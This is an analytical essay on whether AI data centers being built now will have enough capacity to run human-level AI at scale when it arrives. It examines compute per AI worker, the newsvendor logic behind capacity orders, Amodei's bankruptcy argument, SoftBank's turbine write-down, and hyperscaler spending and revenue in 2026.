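# Whether data centers built now will be able to run human-level AI when it arrives

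## The question and the quantities it depends on

AI companies use their chips for two jobs, *training* and *inference*. Training makes a model, which is a network of adjustable connections. The network takes in an example, guesses, receives the right answer and changes its connections a little. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that after millions of such rounds, a network that began in a random state can transcribe speech or tell a dog from a cat. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work. A company pays for a training run once but pays for inference whenever the model works, and a thousand copies working at once take roughly a thousand times the computing power of one.

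Human-level AI would need a model that can do a kind of work as well as a person, and enough chips to run many copies of it. Most forecasts concern the date when such a model is first trained, the *capability threshold*. Few people have studied the *deployment lag*, the time from that threshold until enough hardware runs to serve a stated number of AI workers. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level systems could run at the start, found only three earlier attempts to estimate that number. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can.) According to the essay, if each copy takes a great deal of computing, few can run and the world stays much as it was, but if each takes little, there could be hundreds of millions of new workers almost at once.

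### What the timeline models date

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), shows how forecasters usually arrive at a date. Cotra starts by estimating that the human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, each being one step of arithmetic such as an addition. She multiplies this by ten for an AI model, mostly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. This gives a central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, meaning per second of work at human speed. From the size of such a model, she extrapolates the computing needed to train it. Her medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must work before it learns whether it did well. She then compares this requirement with falling computing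 costs and growing budgets to forecast the year when somebody can afford the training run.

But the forecast is meant to date an effect on the world. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, her interview with Filan (2021), she described a single trained model that would have this effect if many copies ran everywhere, and said she uses the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of the effect. She said the effect might come sooner if a set of specialised models could produce it, or later if training data and practice environments were lacking, but she did not mention a shortage of chips to run the copies.

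*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) closed part of this gap. It separates AI that could readily *perform* a task from AI that could readily *automate* it, which also requires enough running copies to replace every person who now does the task. Davidson's simulation tracks the computing power available for running AI. Its median estimate is about three years between when AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and when it could automate all of them. In a simpler version, Davidson assumed that enough copies would be running soon after AI became able to perform a task, and found that this assumption did little harm to the results.

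That finding depends on Davidson's inputs. He used Cotra's distribution of training requirements, and a world that can carry out training runs of that size has an enormous stock of chips almost by definition. It is a separate question whether the stock would also be large enough if human-level AI came earlier, from a much smaller training run.

### Fleet, takeover share and compute per worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models AGI as a method for turning computing power (compute) into work. Each type of work takes some amount of compute, α, to reproduce. The amount of that work machines do is the compute spent on it divided by α, and the total compute spent on all types of work cannot exceed what the economy has. Developing AGI makes every α finite, so machines can in principle do every type of work, but it does not increase the supply of compute. Restrepo studies the long run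 and assumes that compute grows without limit, so he does not need to specify how much is available when AGI first arrives.

Applied to that first day, the same division gives an accounting identity:

**AI workers at the threshold = fleet × takeover share ÷ compute per worker**

The *fleet* is all AI chips installed and running on that date. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia data center chip, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two. The unit is rough because how fast a chip can run a model also depends on its memory.

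The *takeover share* is the fraction of the fleet on which the new model could run soon after the threshold. That share is limited because rivals own some of the chips, other customers have contracts for some, and the developer will want to keep training. The takeover share differs from *serving capacity*, the part of the fleet that does inference, because chips can move from training to inference and much of the serving capacity may belong to companies without access to the new model.

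*Compute per worker* is the computing power needed to run one AI worker. An *AI worker* is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time person, on the tasks the AI can do. A program that does the work of ten people counts as ten AI workers.

The following figures are invented for easy arithmetic.

| Case | Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Takeover share | H100-equivalents per worker | AI workers |
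|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 20% | 2 | 1 million |
| Fleet doubles | 20 million | 20% | 2 | 2 million |
| Smaller share | 10 million | 5% | 2 | 250,000 |
| Whole fleet | 10 million | 100% | 2 | 5 million |
| Costly workers | 10 million | 20% | 20 | 100,000 |
| Cheap workers | 10 million | 20% | 0.02 | 100 million |

The takeover share can rise at most fivefold from 20 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent of the world's chips. Compute per worker has no such limit, and it is also the factor people know least about. Cotra's figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, while Restrepo cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18. Using the brain as a yardstick for an AI worker therefore makes the answer vary by a factor of a thousand across these estimates.

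A single figure for compute per worker is an average, because α differs from one type of work to the next. Compute per worker is also linked to the date of the threshold, because developers can often get better results from a model by letting it reason longer before it answers, which uses more computing for each task. *Counting AGIs* considers models that need ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) as a person would need for the same work. A developer willing to use that much computing may cross the threshold earlier, but with fewer AI workers.

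### Enough for what?

Whether the fleet will be large enough depends on what it needs to do. People usually have one of three targets in mind, and these are several orders of magnitude apart.

The smallest target is the research staff of the leading AI laboratories, about 10,000 people. *Counting AGIs* puts the number of researchers behind current progress between thousands and tens of thousands. This target matters more than its size suggests, because AI workers who do AI research could make later models cheaper to run. Davidson expects AGI to multiply the effort that goes into AI software more than tenfold, and the efficiency of that software already doubles about once a year. The comparison somewhat overstates what the AI workers could do, because their experiments would also need chips from the same fleet.

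The next point of comparison is the United States workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, the figure *Counting AGIs* uses for scale. That many AI workers, each as productive as a typical American worker, would amount to a second American workforce.

The largest target is most of the world's workers, rounded to 2 billion people. Forecasts in which AI automates all cognitive work everywhere imply roughly this scale.

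The starting case in the table yields 1 million AI workers, a hundred times the first target. With both the smaller share and the workers that need more compute, the total is 25,000, which is still more than twice that target. Matching the American workforce would take 135 times as many AI workers as the starting case yields, and matching the world's would take 2,000 times as many. The lag may thus be zero for the laboratories and years long for the world, even with the same model and chips. How many years depends on how fast the fleet grows and how fast compute per worker falls.

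Some disagreements about the effects of human-level AI arise because people have different targets in mind. Cole Wyeth, commenting on a forum post about a million simultaneous AGIs, granted that an extra million human-level minds would have a large economic effect but doubted that it would be transformative. That doubt is fair if the million are compared with the world's billions of workers, but it has less force if they all work on AI research.

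### Hardware and adoption

The deployment lag covers only hardware. It is the time the chips would take to arrive if every employer wanted AI workers tomorrow and every law allowed it. Other delays may arise because firms take time to rearrange their work, regulators take time to approve changes, and customers may prefer to deal with people. These delays could easily outlast the chip shortage, but they have different causes and remedies.

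Davidson makes a similar distinction with the word "readily". He says AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish within a year of making it a priority. He leaves open whether they do make it a priority, and lists the lags between developing and deploying AI among the things his framework ignores.

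The two delays overlap, so they should not simply be added together. If offices need five years to reorganise and the chips need three, the chips do not add to the delay. The delays can also be hard to tell apart from outside. When computing power is scarce, its price rises, and employers who seem reluctant to automate are keeping people in jobs a model could do because the computing power is too expensive. Restrepo allows for this by distinguishing feasible from realized automation, since even when machines could do all work, it may be better to leave some tasks to people and use the limited compute elsewhere.

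### Overhang or shortage

People who expect no hardware lag usually speak of a *compute overhang* or hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. This is the definition relevant to deployment, but the term has others. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses it for new algorithms that exploit existing computers far more efficiently than before. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several definitions, and its author would prefer one about how quickly the largest training runs could grow.

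The case for an overhang is that training a language model takes several orders of magnitude more computing power than running one copy, and the chips become available to run copies when training ends. The blog post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) uses the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 24,000 H100 chips, each of which can generate about 2,000 tokens a second when running such a model. If each copy generates 40 tokens a second, the training cluster alone could run about a million copies. The post assumes that the same ratios will hold for a human-level model.

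Data centers built now may not be able to run human-level AI when it arrives, and Cotra's figures show how much the number of copies they could run depends on the size of the training run. A training run of 10^31 FLOP that lasts 100 days requires hardware capable of about 10^24 FLOP per second. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, that hardware could run some 100 million copies at human speed. If each copy needs the same compute but the training run is only 10^27 FLOP, close to what *Counting AGIs* projected for the largest runs of 2026, the hardware supports about 12,000 copies. A model that takes so little training would probably also need less compute to run, which would raise the number of copies by an unknown amount. devrandom concedes that if developers reach human level by combining many weaker models, each working system takes more hardware and the overhang shrinks.

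The opposite view is that most of the capacity will have to be built after human-level AI arrives. AI Impacts also describes this case, in which the software arrives while it is still very expensive to run, and powerful AI stays rare for a time. Present conditions offer some support for this view. In PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated, says Google AI Studio lead*, the head of Google's platform for AI developers guesses that the gap between supply and demand grows by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1 percent a day would multiply the gap nearly fortyfold within a year, so the guess is more a complaint than a measurement. Still, it suggests that today's models already fill the chips that a new model would need. A human-level model would then have to displace other work, which its owners might gladly allow if it earned more.

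A shortage might also correct itself. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power to run could still be smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which would allow many more systems to run. Better algorithms can spread quickly to existing chips, but new chip designs help only after the chips are manufactured and installed in data centers.

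The two views are less opposed than they seem, because an overhang exists only relative to a target. The fleet in the table is a large overhang for a research laboratory but a severe shortage for a national economy. For the larger targets, whether there is enough capacity depends on when companies build. *Anticipatory investment* is capacity ordered before the model that will use it exists. *Reactive investment* is capacity ordered only after AI has visibly reached human level. It arrives one *lead time* later, which is the time from the decision to build until the chips run. If companies waited for proof of human-level AI before ordering capacity for it, the fleet on the first day would be whatever they had already built for earlier, weaker models.

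## Why companies order data centers before the demand exists

Data center capacity available in 2028 depends on decisions companies made in 2026 or earlier. A data center needs a site, electricity, a building and chips, and each takes a different amount of time to obtain. Builders measure a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

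### From site to running chips

A developer first needs land and permission to build on it. How long it takes to get them depends on local politics, which became less favourable in the United States in November 2026. Several winners of that month's midterm elections had campaigned for moratoriums on new data centers, including in Texas, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The head of CoreWeave told Reuters that closer scrutiny could slow construction across the industry, but he did not expect it to change his company's plans much. CoreWeave is a *neocloud*, a young company that rents out AI chips and buys them largely with borrowed money.

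Electricity can take much longer. Developers wait years for a grid connection, and many have turned to on-site gas turbines instead. But waiting lists for turbines reach into the early 2030s, according to UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. A company that joins the list in late 2026 could wait four years or more for its turbines. Brent Nelson of the energy firm Ascend Analytics thinks most data centers might do better with a smaller grid connection and large batteries for peak demand.

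SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, began reserving gas turbines around the end of 2024. In February 2026 its subsidiary SB Energy announced a 9.2 GW gas power plant in Ohio, which SoftBank plans to start building early in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* (2026). Construction would begin more than two years after the first turbine reservations. The plant would power a neighbouring 8 GW data center that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is to lease.

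The data center itself is quicker to build. Dario Amodei, who runs the Claude developer Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that it takes "a year or two" to build out or reserve one. That is a customer's rough estimate, and suppliers sometimes deliver late. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted between July and September 2026, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

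Companies install chips last, and they do it quickly once a building has power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that pace, Amazon would add about 2.3 million chips a year. But an advanced chip takes months to manufacture, and buyers wait longer when the factories are full. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) lists both advanced chips and power as supply bottlenecks.

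A chip owner can sometimes skip the construction stage by using another company's building. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun to place them in other companies' data centers. According to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, explained that Google then doesn't have to build its own site first. This helps Google, but it increases the number of AI chips running worldwide only if the other company has spare power and space.

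Developers work on several of these stages at once, so the completion date depends on the slowest stage rather than the sum of the lead times. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028, the owners of the fleet will have ordered their newest chips some months earlier and committed to their newest buildings in 2027 at the latest. Those who generate their own power may have reserved the turbines in 2024 or 2025. A company that became convinced in the middle of 2028 could order more chips, but it might not have the buildings or power to run them. The fleet that exists when human-level AI arrives will therefore reflect what companies believed between one and four years earlier, and its size will be limited by whichever part they ordered too little of.

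### How much to order

Economists call this kind of decision the *newsvendor problem*. A newspaper seller buys his papers in the morning, before he knows how many people will want one. Each paper he is short costs him the profit on a sale (Cu, the cost of being under), and each unsold paper costs him what he paid for it (Co, the cost of being over).

Suppose he has decided on Q papers and wonders whether to add one more. He will sell it if demand turns out higher than Q. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is Q or less, the extra paper earns Cu with probability 1 − F(Q) and loses Co with probability F(Q). Adding papers pays as long as

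Cu × (1 − F(Q)) > Co × F(Q),

so he should stop at the quantity where

**F(Q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).**

The same rule applies to data centers. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar's worth of capacity earns 60 cents of profit if customers use it and loses the whole dollar if they don't. Cu is then 0.6, Co is 1, and the rule gives 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 percent. The company should order enough capacity to have a 37.5 percent chance of meeting all demand. That is less than median demand, so the company would expect to run short more often than not, but it would still be right to order no more.

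Now suppose the company sees five equally likely levels of demand for its capacity in 2028: 2, 3, 4, 6 and 40 GW, the last if human-level AI has arrived. Median demand is 4 GW and average demand is 11 GW, but under the rule the company orders 3 GW. It would still order 3 GW if demand in the last case were 400 GW. With a fixed profit per unit, only the probability of that case matters, so a one-in-five chance of human-level AI affects the order no more than the same chance of any other high-demand case.

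But the profit per unit might rise if human-level AI existed and chips were scarce, because a gigawatt of capacity that could run the AI might earn far more than a gigawatt earns today. In the table, the profit stays at 60 cents in the four ordinary cases and changes only in the human-level case.

| Profit per dollar of capacity in the human-level case | Best order |
|---|---|
| $0.60 | 3 GW |
| $3 | 6 GW |
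| $5 | 40 GW |

The order jumps from 6 GW to 40 GW when the potential profit passes $4 per dollar of capacity. The extra 34 GW would be used only if human-level AI arrives, so each dollar spent on them has one chance in five of earning the high profit and four chances in five of being lost. If the probability of human-level AI were 10 percent, the profit would have to exceed $9 per dollar, and at 5 percent it would have to exceed $19. A company that considers human-level AI unlikely could therefore still build for it, provided it expects to keep enormous profits. It would have less reason to expect them if its rivals were also building for human-level AI, because the extra capacity would bring prices down.

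Anthropic's figures can be used to check whether the 60 cents is realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that the company told prospective investors in October 2026 that it had earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. That leaves 70 cents before salaries and other costs, which raises the rule's result to 41 percent. When unused capacity is a total loss, the newsvendor percentage equals the profit margin on the capacity, and Financial Express' *Anthropic's Q3 revenue sees 45% revenue surge as IPO nears* gives Anthropic's adjusted gross margin as 85 percent. At that percentage, the company in the example would order the full 40 GW. However, gross margin counts only the direct costs of serving customers, so it leaves out most of the computing used to train new models.

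The right figure is probably between 41 and 85 percent, since Anthropic would soon lose its customers if it stopped training. Both numbers are uncertain because, as Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* notes, Anthropic has not explained how it calculates its adjusted results or whether its revenue includes the share that its cloud partners keep. An AI developer can also use idle capacity for research, which lowers Co and raises the best order. Margins alone therefore don't make a clear case for under-building. The stronger reason for caution is that the rule treats a loss as ten times as bad when it is ten times as large, even though a large enough loss would put the company out of business.

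### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

Amodei illustrated this point on the podcast with deliberately round numbers. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because of the lead time, Anthropic would have to commit well in advance to the computing needed for $1 trillion in revenue. That computing would cost $1 trillion a year for perhaps five years, or $5 trillion in all.

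If revenue came to $800 billion against a computing bill of $1 trillion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company. He fears much larger shortfalls. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Anthropic therefore bought enough computing for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for another full year of tenfold growth. When he made this choice, he had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two.

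The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that Amodei's caution was consistent with his hunch. Patel said he would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses. The geniuses could start their own companies if established ones were slow to hire them, and an AI developer could use them for AI research. Amodei replied that breakthroughs take time to produce revenue, since even a cure for a disease has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution. He expects this to go faster than for any earlier technology, but a one-year delay is enough to ruin a company that has bought computing for the full forecast. He asked whether buying $1 trillion of computing a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion a year. Patel answered that it would if a competitor were buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

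The argument assumes that a company can't get rid of capacity it has signed for, but it could try to rent its spare chips to someone else. If Anthropic's revenue fell far short because AI was less useful than hoped, its competitors would have spare chips too, and rents would be low just when Anthropic needed the money. Renting out chips would help much more if the shortfall came from losing customers to a rival.

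Amodei also has reasons to present his purchases as prudent. He said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some other developers, and he accused unnamed competitors of not understanding the risks they were taking. His reasoning still applies to any company whose contracts are large compared with its other income. It applies less well to the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, because they have income from shops, advertising or office software to cover a bad year. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Amazon (2026). A company with that much income can afford to order closer to the amount the newsvendor rule gives. An AI developer can then rent from that company and leave it with part of the risk.

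Amodei thinks the industry as a whole is building for something like his forecast, even though no single company dares to. He estimated the industry's construction in 2026 at 10 to 15 GW and expected this to triple every year. By 2028 or 2029, the capacity would cost several trillion dollars a year, roughly the spending Patel thought a believer in human-level AI should want. Amodei made these estimates in his head during the interview, and the forecast tripling depended on orders companies had not yet placed.

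### SoftBank's turbines

In November 2026 SoftBank reported a $3.7 billion write-down, or loss in recorded value, on power equipment it had ordered too early for American data centers. The write-down turned an expected quarterly profit into a loss of about $7.1 billion, SoftBank's first in almost two years (Business Standard, *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*). About $2.9 billion of the write-down was advance payments that the manufacturers won't refund, and another $880 million came from changing and settling contracts (Jolyen, 2026, *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*).

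SoftBank's loss on its turbine reservations came partly from bad timing, which is how Reuters explains it in The Standard, and partly from overbooking. SoftBank told investors that it had placed the orders because it expected shortages, and it has since revised its purchasing plans. It had reserved more than 13 GW of turbines, nearly 50 percent more than it thought it needed. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy intelligence company Noreva, said that developers effectively have to overbook if they want early delivery. Some of the loss was therefore the cost of trying to get turbines sooner. Reports differ on how much SoftBank has cancelled. Tom's Hardware describes it as giving up its remaining reservations, while Jolyen reports that it is still developing its power projects and expects to recover part of its advance payments through them.

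SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company needed to watch how the midterm elections affected confidence in AI. Business Standard presents the change of plan as following the elections. But the loss occurred in the quarter that ended on September 30, about a month before the vote, so the elections are at best a partial explanation.

The same newsvendor rule that justifies caution about chips can justify overbooking turbines. SoftBank had paid about $9.5 billion in advance, or about $0.7 billion per gigawatt if spread evenly over 13 GW. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $10 to $15 billion a year. At the illustrative profit of 60 cents per dollar, a gigawatt that cost $10 billion would earn $6 billion a year, which its owner would lose if the turbines came a year late. With Cu at 6 and Co at 0.7, the rule is to reserve enough turbines to have about a 90 percent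 chance of meeting demand. A company can therefore reasonably reserve power for demand it considers unlikely, then wait before buying the chips.

If many companies did this, the power stage would be ready for a larger fleet than anyone had yet paid for, and the lag after the threshold would shrink. SoftBank's write-down may discourage them. According to UA.News, TechCrunch doesn't expect mass cancellations of gas plants but thinks the sector may grow more slowly than SoftBank had hoped. When SoftBank gives up turbines, the manufacturer can offer those production slots to the next buyer on the list.

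### Whether present models pay for the fleet

Companies may build a large fleet of data centers as a bet on human-level AI, but they may also build one simply because they can sell what today's models do. In that second case, the fleet would keep growing even if no executive expected human-level AI.

The AI developers' revenue is the most direct evidence. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to investor-day attendees who spoke to Reuters (The Standard, *At Anthropic pre-IPO meet*, 2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. Amodei's figure of $9 to $10 billion for 2025, reported by The Decoder (2026), looks like annualized revenue at the end of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $13 billion in August 2025 and was on course for $20 billion by the end of that year,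 according to a Greek version of a Reuters report (Liberal.gr, *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026*, 2025).

This growth surprised Anthropic. In October 2025, its internal target for the end of 2026 was $20 billion in annualized revenue, or $26 billion in the best case. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the actual figure at about $74 billion after the third quarter, and one person at the investor day said Anthropic expected $110 billion by the end of the year. That would be eleven times the $10 billion it had at the start of the year. Amodei had said he could not afford to buy capacity for tenfold growth, which is slightly less.

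Growth varied even more within the year. Revenue grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters, a rate that would multiply it by 37 over a full year. Between the second and third quarters it grew by 45 percent, which would multiply it by a little over four over a year. A company that had ordered computing for tenfold annual growth would have ordered far too little for the spring's growth rate and too much for the autumn's. Amodei said on the podcast that when demand exceeds the forecast, paying customers take up computing that would have gone to research, and profits rise. When demand falls short, researchers get the spare chips and the company loses money.

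The 45 percent is growth over the previous quarter, as The Standard and Mint report. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, wrongly gives it as growth "from a year ago". Revenue of $16.8 billion is 45 percent more than the previous quarter's $11.6 billion. If the 45 percent were growth over a year, Anthropic's revenue would have been $11.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice its actual revenue for that whole year. Growth did slow sharply in the autumn of 2026, but the new rate would still double revenue in about six months.

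Cloud companies, which rent computing to AI developers and other customers, also grew quickly. The market for cloud infrastructure was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The market's growth rate had risen for twelve quarters in a row. Sales rose 39 percent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud, though Google's figure includes chips it sells to other data center operators.

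These companies also have long order backlogs, which are signed contracts whose revenue they have not yet recorded. Google Cloud's stood at $561 billion, and Alphabet expects to turn more than 55 percent of this into revenue within 24 months, CNA reports. That is about $310 billion, while Google Cloud would bring in $246 billion over two years at its present rate, so the backlog alone would cover two years of revenue at that rate plus some growth. The backlog at AWS was $578 billion and had at least doubled in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call.

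The value of a backlog depends on whether customers can pay, and some of the largest customers are AI developers. Anthropic alone has committed at least $518 billion over a decade to cloud services, computing and infrastructure, and Google and Amazon are both suppliers to the company and investors in it. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies computing costs of about $40 billion a year, while its commitments average $52 billion a year. On these figures, it would need to grow by less than a third to cover that average, a modest requirement for a company that grew by 45 percent in three months. However, the payments may not be spread evenly over the decade, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

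Companies also report that they have no spare capacity. Jassy said that customers take up Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it, and Hood said that Microsoft still has "demand that exceeds supply". Sellers have an incentive to tell investors this, and some of the demand comes from developers training models that have not yet earned any revenue. Figures on actual use are stronger evidence. IT Masters Mag reports that Google's models processed almost 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, 40 percent more than in the previous quarter and over four times as many as a year earlier. Amazon says that the number of tokens processed on Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models for customers, grew nearly seventeenfold in a year.

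### Negative cash flow and slower growth

Despite all these sales, two of the largest builders spend more than their operations bring in. *Free cash flow* is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure (*capex*), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after minus $5.9 billion in the second, which was its first negative quarter in 22 years as a public company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's capex equalled 121 percent of the cash from its operations, and that it sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of stock.

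Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to the end of September, down from $14.8 billion in the preceding twelve months. Some coverage, including CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), opens by describing a massive cash burn in the third quarter, but the $42.4 billion is the total for all twelve months.

Data centers can be profitable even when a company's free cash flow is negative. The company pays for a building and its chips at the start and earns the money back over years, so any business that expands fast enough will run short of cash. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the quarter, and AWS made $17.8 billion. Cash from operations covered about four fifths of Amazon's net capex over the year and about the same share of Alphabet's in the third quarter. The rest had to come from savings,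 lenders or shareholders. Much of the operating cash came from shops and advertising, so older businesses and investors are helping to pay for data centers that customers of present models fill.

This matters because the older businesses can weaken on their own. Google Search revenue grew by 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 17 percent in the second, and Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever even though its cloud revenue had doubled. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Bloomberg that investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex". Alphabet and Amazon nonetheless plan to spend much more in 2027. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, and it lowered its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. The cut is weak evidence that Microsoft wants less capacity, given the late deliveries and the unmet demand that Hood described.

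Anthropic's figures show clearer signs of a slowdown. Its quarterly growth has fallen, and Business Standard reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have cut prices to compete for customers, and that Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's large customers, increasingly use their own AI tools. Anthropic also chose to reduce its sales to developers who train their models on Claude's output, a practice called *distillation* that had brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Lower prices can increase the use of computing while reducing the revenue that pays for it, so the owners of full data centers may still be unable to finance new ones. Investors have also become less willing to provide money. OpenAI raised about $11 billion after first seeking $30 billion, and CoreWeave said it would stay out of the unsecured debt market.

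### How much building needs no belief in human-level AI

Comparing current revenue with the cost of the capacity Amodei expects the industry to build gives a rough answer. The last column shows the cost of each year's new capacity alone, using his range of $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt.

| Year | Capacity built that year | Annual cost of that new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion |
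| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | about 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | about 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion |

According to Synergy, AI services make up around a third of the cloud market, or some $56 billion a quarter. That is $224 billion a year, about as much as the upper estimate for the capacity built in 2026. This comparison overstates the demand for new capacity because the same revenue must also pay for older capacity, and part of it is investors' money that AI developers pass on to cloud companies. But it also leaves out the chips that Google and Meta use for their own products, which add to demand. Allowing for both, ordinary demand for present models can probably justify most of what companies are finishing in 2026.

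Ordering the capacity planned for 2027 requires more confidence in future demand. Together with the 2026 capacity, it would cost between $400 and $825 billion a year, so AI revenue in the cloud would have to grow to between two and four times its present level. An executive could expect that much growth by assuming that coding tools and chatbots will keep growing as they have recently. Jassy expects less, forecasting that AWS as a whole will grow by a little over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue.

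Ordinary growth can't easily support the figures for 2028 and 2029. Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year, so the capacity of 2029 alone would cost 6 to 9 percent of that. Companies might pay that much for AI that falls short of human level, if it saved enough of their employees' time. But investors who don't expect AI at or near human level would have little reason to finance construction on that scale. Most of those data centers are still plans or reservations that their backers can abandon.

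The deployment lag therefore depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, the available data centers will be those that companies built to sell chatbots and coding tools, and whether anyone expected human-level AI will have made little difference. If it arrives in 2029, capacity will depend on how many companies were willing in 2026 and 2027 to reserve sites and power for demand they could not yet see. SoftBank's cancelled turbines were among these longer-term reservations. A company that stopped expecting human-level AI tomorrow would probably still finish the buildings it plans to open next year, and would first cut the power plants it had reserved for the end of the decade.

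## What has been built: spending, Stargate and operating capacity

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that this was a record, 84 percent above the same quarter of 2025. But a company can spend the money long before any chips run, and some of it never goes to AI chips. Measuring operating capacity therefore requires tracing the spending to data centers and checking which of them are running.

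### What the hyperscalers spend

| Period | Combined capex of the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| January to September 2026 | over $515 billion |
| 2026, companies' forecasts in October | $720–740 billion |

The 2024 figure is calculated from Fitzgerald's remark that spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone equalled 84 percent of the 2024 total. The 2025 figure is a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported, and it may treat leased equipment differently. On these numbers, spending grew by about 64 percent in 2025 and will grow by 75 to 80 percent in 2026. In January, the companies' forecasts for 2026 totalled only about $640 billion.

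Microsoft's share of the total needs checking, because its financial year runs from July to June. A Taiwanese report, udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, applies the company's $170 billion forecast to the year ending in June 2027 in one place and to calendar 2027 in another. Neither period fits the report's other numbers. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to spend over $50 billion in the fourth. If the forecast covered the year ending in June 2027, that would leave less than $75 billion for the first half of 2027, when its finance chief, Hood, expects spending to accelerate. If it covered calendar 2027, Microsoft would spend less per quarter on average than it does already. Fitzgerald counts the forecast as calendar 2026, which implies about $75 billion for the first half of that year. That is plausible because Microsoft's spending has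 been rising, so the $170 billion probably belongs in the 2026 total.

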